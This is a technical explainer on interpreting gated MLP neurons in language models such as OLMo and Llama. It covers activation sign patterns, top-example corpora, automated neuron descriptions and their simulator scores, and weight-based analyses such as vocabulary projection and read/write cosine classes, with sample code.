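The run took about five days on one A100 GPU. The forward passes can account for only a small part of that time, but the program also had to compare about 7 trillion activations with the lists. Gerstner and Schütze think more efficient code is possible. After the run, making a page for one neuron takes 30 to 60 seconds. The website has pages for only a few selected neurons, but the downloadable data cover every neuron, so they can also be used to compute statistics on the whole model. For example, Gerstner and Schütze found that the more similar a neuron's w_in and w_out are, the less often its gate tends to be positive.

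### Neuron 31.9634

Their main example is neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer (the numbering starts at 0). Its w_out points towards the unembedding vector for "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely. Both w_gate and w_in point roughly the opposite way. Because these two vectors are similar, one would expect x_gate and x_in to have the same sign most of the time, which would make most activations positive. The recorded activations contradict this:

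| x_gate | x_in | Effect on "again" | Share of tokens | Strongest activation | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | raises | part of the remaining 15% | 3.48 | no clear pattern |
| + | − | lowers | 67.7% | −5.12 | before "meanwhile", "instead", "later" |
| − | + | lowers | part of the remaining 15% | not given | no clear pattern |
| − | − | raises | 17.34% | 1.58 | where "again" fits |

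The last row has the examples that match the weights. One is the token "once", as in "once again". At that token, the residual stream already points somewhat towards "again". Both reading vectors point away from that direction, so x_gate and x_in are negative. This makes the activation positive, and the neuron adds more of "again" to the stream.

These activations are small because Swish never goes below about −0.28. Even an activation of 1.58 required x_in to be below −5.6. A list of the largest positive activations would therefore contain only cases from the first row. The largest is on "door", before "often", and the second largest is on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". A researcher with only that list would probably have given up on the neuron. Adding a list of the largest negative activations would show "meanwhile" and "instead", but still not "again".

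(In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze give the two largest extremes as +5.12 and −3.48, because they used the opposite signs for w_in and w_out.)

That earlier paper also offers a hypothesis to explain the puzzling first row. Because of superposition, the stream may sometimes point away from "again" by accident in text unrelated to the word, and the neuron would then cancel that accidental component.

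The 17.34% is the share of tokens where both readings are negative, about 3.5 million in the sample. Nobody has counted the share where "again" fits. Gerstner and Schütze also chose this neuron because its w_out matches a few vocabulary entries unusually well, so they knew which word to look for. It is hard to say how many other neurons have readable behaviour when the gate is negative.

For some neurons, an ordinary list of the top-activating texts would have been enough. Neuron 28.9766 activates most strongly, at 18.63, on "Oh" where the text continues with "well", and its largest activation of the opposite sign is only 3.66. Several neurons in layer 4 each respond to a single country, such as Egypt or Denmark.

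### What counts as firing

Unlike ReLU, Swish almost never returns exactly zero, so researchers need a rule for when a gated neuron counts as firing, and their rules differ. In its analysis of Llama neurons, *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a neuron as activated when Swish(x_gate) is positive, whatever the sign of x_in. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) treats SwiGLU as similar to ReLU and counts positive activations. Neuron 31.9634 fires on at least 67.7% of tokens under the first rule and at most 32.3% under the second.

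Both rules also give an activation of 0.001 the same weight as one of 5. It is safer to report all four sign frequencies and the share of tokens on which the activation exceeds a stated threshold.

### What a survey of OPT models found

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), the best-known survey of firing patterns, was written before gated models became standard. It studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion weights. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network.

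Some of the neurons that seem dead may just be very selective. A neuron that fires once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead in this test, but it would have fired about 1,800 times over OPT's 180 billion training tokens.

Voita and colleagues also found neurons that detect particular tokens. They counted a neuron if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firing and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens was present. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Most detect variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Over 80% of them suppress the tokens they detect, which suggests that the model actively removes information about the current word as it predicts the next one. Other neurons respond to sequences of two or three tokens.

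A few neurons fire according to position, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fire in certain stretches of the input and together cover all 2,048 positions. The larger models have no neurons this precise, though some fire only before or after a certain position.

There seems to be no comparable count for OLMo or Llama, and the OPT numbers may not carry over. OPT adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, whereas Llama and OLMo handle position inside attention. But a small model that Voita and colleagues trained without position vectors still developed the simpler before-or-after kind of position neuron, so Llama and OLMo may have some too.

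The result on dead neurons is less certain to hold for other models. The OPT model with 350 million weights had none, and it was also the only OPT model to normalise after each block instead of before. OLMo 2 also normalises after each block, but it rescales only the block's output, while the OPT model adds that output to the residual stream and then rescales the whole stream. Even a count of dead neurons in Llama might therefore be wrong for OLMo 2.

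*Stochastic activations* (2025) has the closest thing to a newer count of dead neurons. It experiments with models loosely based on Llama 3 that can run with ReLU in place of Swish. In one of the MLP weight matrices, a large fraction of the rows were almost zero, with less than a thousandth of the average length. Neurons with such weights are dead on any text, so finding them doesn't require a corpus. But unlike standard Llama models, these models were trained to work with ReLU. Results from OPT also may not carry over to gated models. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights of 12 gated models and found that neurons whose output opposes what they detect were mostly in the later layers, whereas OPT's token detectors are in the early ones.

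### The corpus shapes the apparent concept

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the same top-example analysis on four sets of sentences. BERT is an older Google model that turns a sentence into vectors instead of predicting the next word. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, its top examples were sentences about historical events that began with a date, and in novels they were sentences about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these sets would have reached a convincing but wrong conclusion about what the unit responds to.

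Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets where both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples of a unit | 80% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be similar, whether or not the direction has a meaning of its own. Unusual sentences also account for many of the top activations. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest produced 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted without them.

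The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output, where no nonlinearity singles out the axes, so it is not very surprising that random directions did equally well. The result doesn't show that the same is true of MLP neurons. But the problem with the corpus could affect any unit. Neuron 30.10972 in OLMo-7B, which promotes "when", has many of its strongest activations on "at" in places that call for "at once". One such text continues with "as soon as" instead. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that this text comes from software that swaps words for synonyms, and that the model also saw versions with "at when" in training. Without text of this kind in the corpus, the neuron's list of top activations would look quite different.

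Using the model's own training mix reduces the problem, which is another advantage of OLMo, but rare kinds of text still seldom appear among the top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. It also helps to mix in sets of random sentences when reading the top examples, since people saw patterns in some random sets too.

### The rest of the range

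Neuron 31.9634 had a positive gate and a negative x_in on about 13.5 million tokens. GLUScope lists 16 of them, and the neuron may do something else on the rest.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compares news stories from different parts of a unit's activation range in Llama-3.2-3B. For unit 1525, which the paper associates with science and technology, stories near the average activation were about computer chips. Stories at the upper end were more about the technology business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and those at the lower end included genetically altered "marathon" runners. A list of only the top-activating stories would have missed those about chips. This illustrates the risk of relying on such lists, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in MLP neurons, because the paper gives only three stories for each point and its units are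 coordinates of the residual stream.

The lower end of a range can also mislead. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron in a small model whose input to GELU is highest on verbs such as "whispered" and lowest on "is" and "are". The lowest values, around −7, are further from zero than the highest, which are under 4. But GELU turns −7 into practically zero, so the neuron writes almost nothing on "is" and "are". In a gated neuron, an activation of −7 would be a strong contribution.

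One remedy is to sample examples from the whole range of activations. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger does this for GPT-2 small, showing examples from bands such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. Another is to test a description in both directions, as Voita and colleagues did for token detectors. If the top examples suggest that country names activate a neuron strongly, a broader sample is still needed to check whether most country names activate it and whether most of its activity is related to countries.

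### Where to look up a neuron

Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda launched in 2022, made it easy to browse the texts that most activate each neuron. According to Garde and colleagues, it covers 25 models and has 20 texts per neuron. DeepDecipher adds a search from a token to the neurons that respond to it, though at launch this worked for only one small model. In that model, eight neurons responded to "apple", five of them to the company and two to the fruit.

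A public dataset has 32 snippets for each neuron in Llama-3-8B. They come from running the model on 4 million passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, so a neuron that responds to slang or forum arguments may appear to respond to more scholarly text. The run took about 12 hours on one GPU, far less than GLUScope's, although it covered about 25 times as much text. But the dataset has only one list per neuron, containing the highest activations, so it leaves out strong negative activations and mixes the two kinds of positive activation. It also doesn't cover Llama 3.1, which has the same number of neurons but different weights.

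| Resource | Models | Text | Examples per neuron | Separates sign combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | 25 older or small models | 1.7 to 9 billion tokens | 20 | no |
| Llama-3-8B snippets | Llama-3-8B | about 500 million tokens | 32 | no |
| GLUScope | OLMo-7B-0424 | about 20 million tokens | 256 | yes |

By mid-2026, Gerstner's page on Hugging Face also had activation data for the neurons of Google's Gemma-2-2B. For other gated models, including OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, a researcher can run the GLUScope scripts or code like the example above.

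Neuronpedia is the largest site of this kind, but it now has little on neurons. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls starting it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of the small GPT-2 model, partly with Neuroscope's data. In 2024 its focus shifted to supporting interpretability researchers more broadly. The releases on its front page are now mostly SAEs and other learned features. Its *Olmo-3-1025-7B* page lists a single SAE, trained on the residual stream at layer 16, and no neurons. A feature page looks much like a neuron page, with top examples and an index number, but the feature is unrelated to the neuron with the same number.

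## Writing and scoring neuron descriptions automatically

Working out what a neuron's top examples have in common is slow. Choi, Huang and colleagues report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), a study from the research organisation Transluce, that a human expert needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take almost 14 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore show the examples to a language model and ask it for a description. Because the description may be wrong, they also need an automatic way to check it.

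### How the scoring works

The usual check uses a second model, the simulator. It reads the description and some new text, but not the neuron's activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations, taken over all tokens in all the excerpts. With a for a real activation, p for a predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages:

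score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations. A score of 0 means that they are no help. Here is an invented neuron on a six-token text, with predictions from three possible descriptions:

| Token | Real activation | "Country names" | "Country names and, less strongly, months" | "Travel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
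| She | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| flew | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| to | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Egypt | 8 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

For "country names", the top of the fraction is 60 and the two sums under the root are 50 and 83.3, so the score is 60 / 64.5 = 0.93. Halving all the predictions would not change the score, because it measures whether the pattern is right and ignores the size of the activations. Squaring the score gives the share of the variance in the activations that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling, so a score of 0.6 means only 36%.

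### OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2

The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe and simulate all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 received five top-activating 64-token excerpts for each neuron.

Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and Choi and colleagues cite an average score of 0.151. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, that humans still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores improved when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

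Bills and colleagues also tried ablation scoring, a check that takes more compute. They replaced GPT-2's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much its output changed. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes the correlation score as a reasonable substitute for this check. But a description can pass both tests without mentioning what the neuron does to the output, because both depend only on predicting the activations correctly. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or might help it count sentences.

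### Transluce's database for Llama

Choi and colleagues at Transluce used a cheaper version of the method to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta trained further to follow instructions. They collected top examples from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They marked the strongly activating tokens with double braces instead of listing every token's activation, which led to better descriptions.

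OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned for the task, then wrote 25 candidate descriptions from 10 to 20 of these examples at a time. The simulator, a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored each candidate on 20 other top excerpts and five random ones, and the best candidate went into the database. The random excerpts penalise descriptions that are too broad. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for neuron 8883 in layer 31, whose top excerpts include the English label "NOTABUG" and the Italian word "stabilito":

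| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

A single attempt could easily have produced one of the bad ones. "Stability" even sounds more like a concept than the right answer does.

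Writing the descriptions for the whole database cost $15,951 and simulation cost $5,174, which together come to about $0.046 per neuron. At the same rate, OLMo 2 7B's 352,256 neurons would cost about $16,000. Choi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to write descriptions, and it scored slightly better than GPT-4o-mini. They used GPT-4o-mini's descriptions in the database because they had already found it faster to run at scale. Transluce offers the weights of this Llama describer and the simulator on Hugging Face. Using them on OLMo would require matching up the tokens, since the simulator makes one prediction per Llama token and OLMo divides text differently.

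To compare the automatic descriptions with human ones, an expert from the Transluce team described 100 random neurons. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. This comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because the expert tried about three descriptions per neuron against the model's 25, and the simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the ones it was scoring. With an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct model as the simulator, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, but both averages fell by more than a third, to 0.38 and 0.34. Because scores depend this much on the simulator, the 0.61 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.151.

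Because Llama's neurons are gated, the database has two descriptions for each, one for strongly positive activations and one for strongly negative ones. One neuron has its most negative activations on passages about places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound, and its most positive on passages that mention the East Coast or the eastern Sierra. Two descriptions are still too few for some neurons. For OLMo's neuron 31.9634, the same procedure would produce two descriptions that don't mention "again", because the neuron's activations are weak where that word fits.

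### What can raise or lower a score

Part of a description's score can come from recognising the right excerpts without identifying which words in them matter. Researchers usually test a description on a mixture of top excerpts and random ones, and the top excerpts have higher activations overall. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how much this could contribute for 400 of OpenAI's neurons. GPT-4's simulated activations scored 0.160 on average. A rule that ignored the description and predicted 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227. GPT-4 wasn't told which excerpts were the top ones, so it had not used this rule. But a simulator could score 0.2 on these data by recognising the top excerpts, without locating any activating words.

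Chen separates the two sources of credit with a formula:

score = r_w × √((1 − η²)(1 − η̂²)) + r_b × η × η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between excerpts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted averages. Suppose a simulator predicts an excerpt's true average for every token in it. Then η̂ and r_b are both 1, the first term disappears and the score equals η. For the 400 neurons, η was 0.288 on average, well above GPT-4's score.

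The second term has some value, because a description can legitimately raise it by naming the subject of the top excerpts. Chen also tested whether the description matters by giving the simulator another neuron's description as a control. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197 with GPT-4's descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain some information, but not much.

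Fuzzing, another test common in SAE research, also has a shortcut. A judge model sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. For 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small, the software had marked more tokens in the non-activating excerpts than in the activating ones. A rule that was given the number of marks in the non-activating excerpts and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, against 83.8% for the judge models. Chen found that the scores themselves reveal little about the descriptions, but found no evidence that the uneven marking had put features in the wrong order.

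A score also depends on which excerpts are sampled. This was the main finding of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which repeatedly scored SAE features of two models using different random draws of activating examples. The average simulation score was fairly stable, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Rewording a description had far less effect.

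The scores of Transluce's neurons seem steadier. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions of 100 neurons on two separate sets of excerpts, the results differed by only 0.04 on average. One likely reason is that Transluce selected its excerpts from billions of tokens, while van der Ben and colleagues selected theirs from about 320,000 (10,000 passages of 32 tokens). Scoring neurons on a small corpus should give results closer to theirs.

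### Testing a description on new text

A description that fits the top excerpts may still be wrong about other text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read OpenAI's descriptions literally, as claims that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. Choi and colleagues found "Bible" neurons in Llama that activated on text unrelated to the Bible.

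Researchers can have a language model write sentences to test a description instead of searching a corpus for them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for five sentences that should activate a neuron according to its description and five that should not. They ran Llama on all ten and took the neuron's highest activation in each sentence. The description passed if the average was higher for the first five. Transluce's descriptions passed for 89.8% of the 2,560 neurons tested.

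The test is lenient, since a meaningless description would pass about half the time. The description "European cities" could pass even if the neuron responds only to "Paris", because a single mention of Paris in the five sentences could raise the average enough. A stricter version would count how many of the matching sentences activate the neuron and replace the unrelated sentences with near misses, such as sentences about European rivers or Asian cities.

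### What the neuron does to the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based only on the top examples would not have mentioned war.

They therefore tried two ways of describing a unit from its effect, neither of which needs a large corpus. The first, vocabulary projection, uses only the unit's writing vector and the unembedding matrix to list the tokens the unit promotes or suppresses. For the second, they ran the model on 32 random prompts, set the unit to a high value and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. GPT-4o mini then turned each list of tokens into a description.

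To test whether a description matched the effect, they generated three sets of text, one with the neuron amplified and two with other neurons amplified instead. A judge model then picked the set that best fitted the description, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's neurons were:

| Source of the description | Passed the sentence test | Judge picked the right set |
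|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Top examples, best of many candidates (Transluce) | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Tokens that changed when the neuron was amplified | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| Top-example and both output-based descriptions, joined | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Transluce's descriptions were the best at predicting what activates a neuron, but only slightly better than guessing at predicting its effect. Combined descriptions did nearly as well as the best ones on both tests. Even the output-based descriptions failed the effect test more than half the time, but some of these failures may be due to the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy. They also suggest that MLP neurons are hard to steer because each layer changes the residual stream only gradually. Huang and colleagues similarly found that neurons in GPT-2 XL had little or no causal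 effect on the concepts in their descriptions.

Output-based descriptions can also help find text that activates a unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features of Gemma-2-2B with no known activating text and built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that the two output methods produced. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those from the MLP layers. Trying a few such prompts on neurons that seem dead in a corpus would take little compute.

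Most neuron descriptions are published without a test of how the neuron affects the model's output. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), lists eleven studies that used simulation scores and three that tested a description by amplifying or otherwise changing the unit. Newer work focuses more on the output. *ADAG* (2026), which labels groups of neurons, uses a simulator to predict how strongly a neuron promotes or suppresses possible continuations. Avrahamy and colleagues' ROTATE method gets better descriptions from the weights.

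### One sentence for several meanings

A single description can miss much of a polysemantic neuron's behaviour and still score well. If a neuron fires with equal strength on 20 of 100 tokens, ten in legal text and ten in recipes, a description that mentions only legal text would score 0.67, which is above Transluce's average. If the neuron had five equally common meanings, a description of just one would score 0.41. A description that is too broad can also score well. One that covers 40 tokens, including all 20 on which the neuron fires, would score 0.61.

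Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write several descriptions per neuron in *NeuronScope*. GPT-4o first describes the neuron's top examples in as much detail as possible and splits the result into single conditions. A clustering program groups conditions that are worded similarly. For each group, GPT-4o then revises one description for up to five rounds, keeping the version with the highest simulation score. In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups, depending on the layer, about twice as many as in Gemma-2-2B or Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the scores by about 0.05, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5.

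Some of the groups may share a meaning. For example, neuron 12085 in layer 5 gets three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These look more like three guesses about one meaning than three separate meanings. The sample is also unusual, because Liu and colleagues chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer they studied.

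Their most detailed example, neuron 8893 in layer 5, shows how the procedure can go wrong. GPT-4o's first description was about words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. One of the six is about code with oddly placed or empty double braces. Those braces are probably the marks the method puts around activating tokens, so the description may be partly about the prompt rather than the neuron.

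### Checking a description before relying on it

Most of these checks take a few minutes with the recording code for a single neuron:

1. Make sure that the description is for the same model. Transluce's database covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the base model has different weights under the same neuron numbers.
2. Find out whether it describes positive or negative activations, then record x_gate and x_in on a few examples to see which sign combination they belong to.
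3. Run the text in the original format. Transluce put a 30-token chat prefix before every web passage, and a neuron may respond differently without it.
4. Look for the score on text that played no part in choosing the description, and note which simulator produced it. Scores from different simulators are not comparable.
5. Rescore the neuron with a description of some other neuron. If the score hardly drops, the description is not doing the work.
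6. Write ten sentences that fit the description and ten near misses, and count how many of each activate the neuron.
7. Read some examples from the middle of the activation range and look for any that don't fit. They may belong to a second meaning.
8. Before using the description to predict an effect on the output, amplify the neuron on several prompts and compare the new text with what the description would lead one to expect.
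9. If the neuron was chosen for its high score, repeat the scoring with a new draw of excerpts. Van der Ben and colleagues advise caution unless the top-scoring units in two draws overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance.

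## Reading a neuron's role from its weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model can examine a neuron's weight vectors without running the model. Unlike descriptions based on example text, the weights don't depend on which text the researcher used. Examining them is also much faster. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of every neuron in a model in less than a minute on one GPU, while their run to find each neuron's most extreme examples took about 25 hours.

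### Vocabulary projection

A weight vector is a long list of numbers that mean little to a reader, so researchers often start by converting it into tokens. The unembedding matrix U has one column per token, and the model scores a token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that column. Vocabulary projection puts a neuron's weight vector w in the stream's place:

z = wU

The result, z, has one number for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the stream had only two coordinates and w_out were (1, −1). If the columns for "again", "the" and "never" were (2, −1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), their values in z would be 3, 0 and −2. A positive activation would then raise the score of "again" and lower that of "never", and a negative activation would do the reverse. The neuron would not change the score of "the" either way.

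The same multiplication works for w_gate and w_in. A high number for "again" then means that the vector's dot product with the residual stream is positive when the stream already points towards "again" as the next token.

The projection of w_out shows only the neuron's direct effect on the scores. A neuron in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B also changes the inputs to the 21 later layers, and the list of tokens doesn't include that effect.

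Projection works best in middle and late layers. In the first layers the stream mostly represents the current token. It comes to represent a prediction of the next token only in later layers, and U decodes that prediction. For this reason, Avrahamy and colleagues used layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in their main experiments. They could also use layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

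In models whose embedding matrix is separate from U, the embedding matrix sometimes gives more readable results for early layers. One neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B-0424 activates on "Egypt" and, according to Gerstner and Schütze, predicts "ian", as in "Egyptian". When they used the embedding matrix instead of U, "Egypt" appeared among the tokens for all three of the neuron's vectors.

### Kurtosis

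Many projections have no obvious theme. Kurtosis helps to find those that do, because it measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over all tokens. The fourth power gives extreme values most of the weight, and subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a bell curve. Suppose the values for 100,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Setting ten of them to 20 raises the variance by only 4%, but it raises the kurtosis from 0 to about 14.6. High kurtosis therefore suggests that a neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the others.

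Skewness uses the third power where kurtosis uses the fourth, so it keeps the sign. It would be about +0.75 in this example, or −0.75 if the ten values were −20. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls high-kurtosis neurons "prediction" neurons if their skew is positive, since they promote a set of tokens, and "suppression" neurons if it is negative. In OLMo and Llama, skewness can't separate the two types, because a neuron's activation can be negative, which turns promotion into suppression. Gerstner and Schütze guessed each neuron's usual activation sign from the angle between its reading vectors, but they warn that this guess is not very trustworthy.

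To test whether neurons with a single meaning have higher kurtosis, Avrahamy and colleagues examined neurons that earlier research had found to promote one concept each. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 95% of random neurons from the same layers in OLMo-7B, and 90% in Llama-2-7B. Across OLMo 2 7B's checkpoints, kurtosis started near zero and rose sharply early in training, so the tidy token lists are learned. Kurtosis became highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers.

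High kurtosis can also be an artifact of "glitch tokens", which occur so rarely in training that their vectors remain extreme and can dominate a projection. With a strict threshold, Gerstner and Schütze found only 1,729 prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B-0424, or 0.5% of the model's neurons, mostly in the last layers.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze's own method covers every neuron and doesn't need the vocabulary. It tests whether a neuron writes in a direction that it also reads by calculating the cosine similarity of w_out with w_in and with w_gate. They treat a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as clearly different from zero.

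Only the first cosine's sign matters. Reversing both w_in and w_out leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, and it also leaves cos(w_in, w_out) unchanged, but it reverses the sign of cos(w_gate, w_out). The method therefore ignores that sign, which leaves six classes:

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Neurons in OLMo-7B-0424 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 260 |
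| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 122,347 |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 192,377 |

Gerstner and Schütze illustrate the classes with the word "review". In their example, r is the direction in the residual stream that represents "review" as the next word, and v is a direction perpendicular to r that represents that the next word is likely to be a verb.

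An enrichment neuron could have r as all three of its vectors. If the stream contains 2r, both readings are 2, the activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52, and the neuron adds another 3.52r. A depletion neuron with −r as its w_out would subtract 3.52r instead, making "review" less likely.

A conditional enrichment neuron could have v as its w_gate and r as its other two vectors. It then affects "review" mainly when a verb is likely. If the stream contains 2v + 3r, the neuron adds 5.28r, and if it contains 2v − 3r, the neuron subtracts 5.28r. Either way, it strengthens the stream's existing r component, whether that component promotes or suppresses "review". A conditional depletion neuron weakens that component. When the gate value is slightly negative, Swish is also negative, so the two types switch roles.

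A proportional change neuron could have r, the direction for "review", as both its w_gate and w_out, and v, the direction for a likely verb, as its w_in. When the residual stream has a positive component along r, the neuron adds more of r if a verb is likely and subtracts some if one is unlikely. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither w_gate nor w_in detects.

This code calculates the two cosines for one layer of OLMo 2 7B and projects one neuron's w_out onto the vocabulary. It reuses `model` and `tok` from the recording example.

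```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

layer = model.model.layers[20]
w_gate = layer.mlp.gate_proj.weight.float()        # one row per neuron
w_in = layer.mlp.up_proj.weight.float()
w_out = layer.mlp.down_proj.weight.float().T
w_out = w_out * layer.post_feedforward_layernorm.weight.float()

cos_in = F.cosine_similarity(w_in, w_out, dim=1)
cos_gate = F.cosine_similarity(w_gate, w_out, dim=1).abs()

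U = model.lm_head.weight.float() * model.model.norm.weight.float()
z = U @ w_out[500]                                 # neuron 500
print(tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(z.topk(10).indices.tolist()))
```

For OLMo 2, the code multiplies w_out by the gains of the normalisation step after the MLP block, because those gains change the direction in which a neuron writes. For Llama, the gains of `post_attention_layernorm` apply to the reading vectors instead. In both models, the gains of the final normalisation step must also be applied to U.

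### What the classes look like in practice

About 25% of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 45% in OLMo-7B-0424 write along a direction they read. In layers 7 to 11 of the Llama model, the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of the Llama neurons that write along a direction they read belong to the conditional enrichment class, which therefore makes up at least a fifth of the model's neurons. In the last layers, relatively few neurons write along a direction they read, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons. This shift from enrichment towards depletion appeared in all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined.

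Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in the orthogonal output class often belonged to groups whose cosines were centred somewhat above or below zero, so the 25% figure depends heavily on the threshold. They found no cluster around zero, which would be expected if most of these neurons wrote in directions unrelated to what they read.

Cosines close to 1 are also rare, so an enrichment neuron seldom just repeats what it reads. It may respond to "Ireland" by writing something closer to "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the conditional enrichment neurons in early-middle layers gather facts related to a name, which earlier research identified as a first step in recalling facts. They also suggest that depletion neurons in the last layers remove information the model doesn't need for the next token. They had not yet tested either idea by switching the neurons off. Gerstner and three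 co-authors have since written a follow-up, *Weakening neurons*, cited in *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026).

The 2025 paper illustrates each class with one neuron from OLMo-7B-0424. Four of them are:

| Neuron | Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | cos(w_gate, w_out) | Where it activates most strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | enrichment | 0.706 | 0.505 | on the line break after a book description, before "Reviews" |
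| 28.9766 | conditional enrichment | 0.598 | 0.412 | on "Oh", before ", well" |
| 29.10900 | conditional depletion | −0.578 | −0.499 | where "these days" would fit |
| 29.4180 | orthogonal output | 0.067 | −0.406 | on "here or", before "there" |

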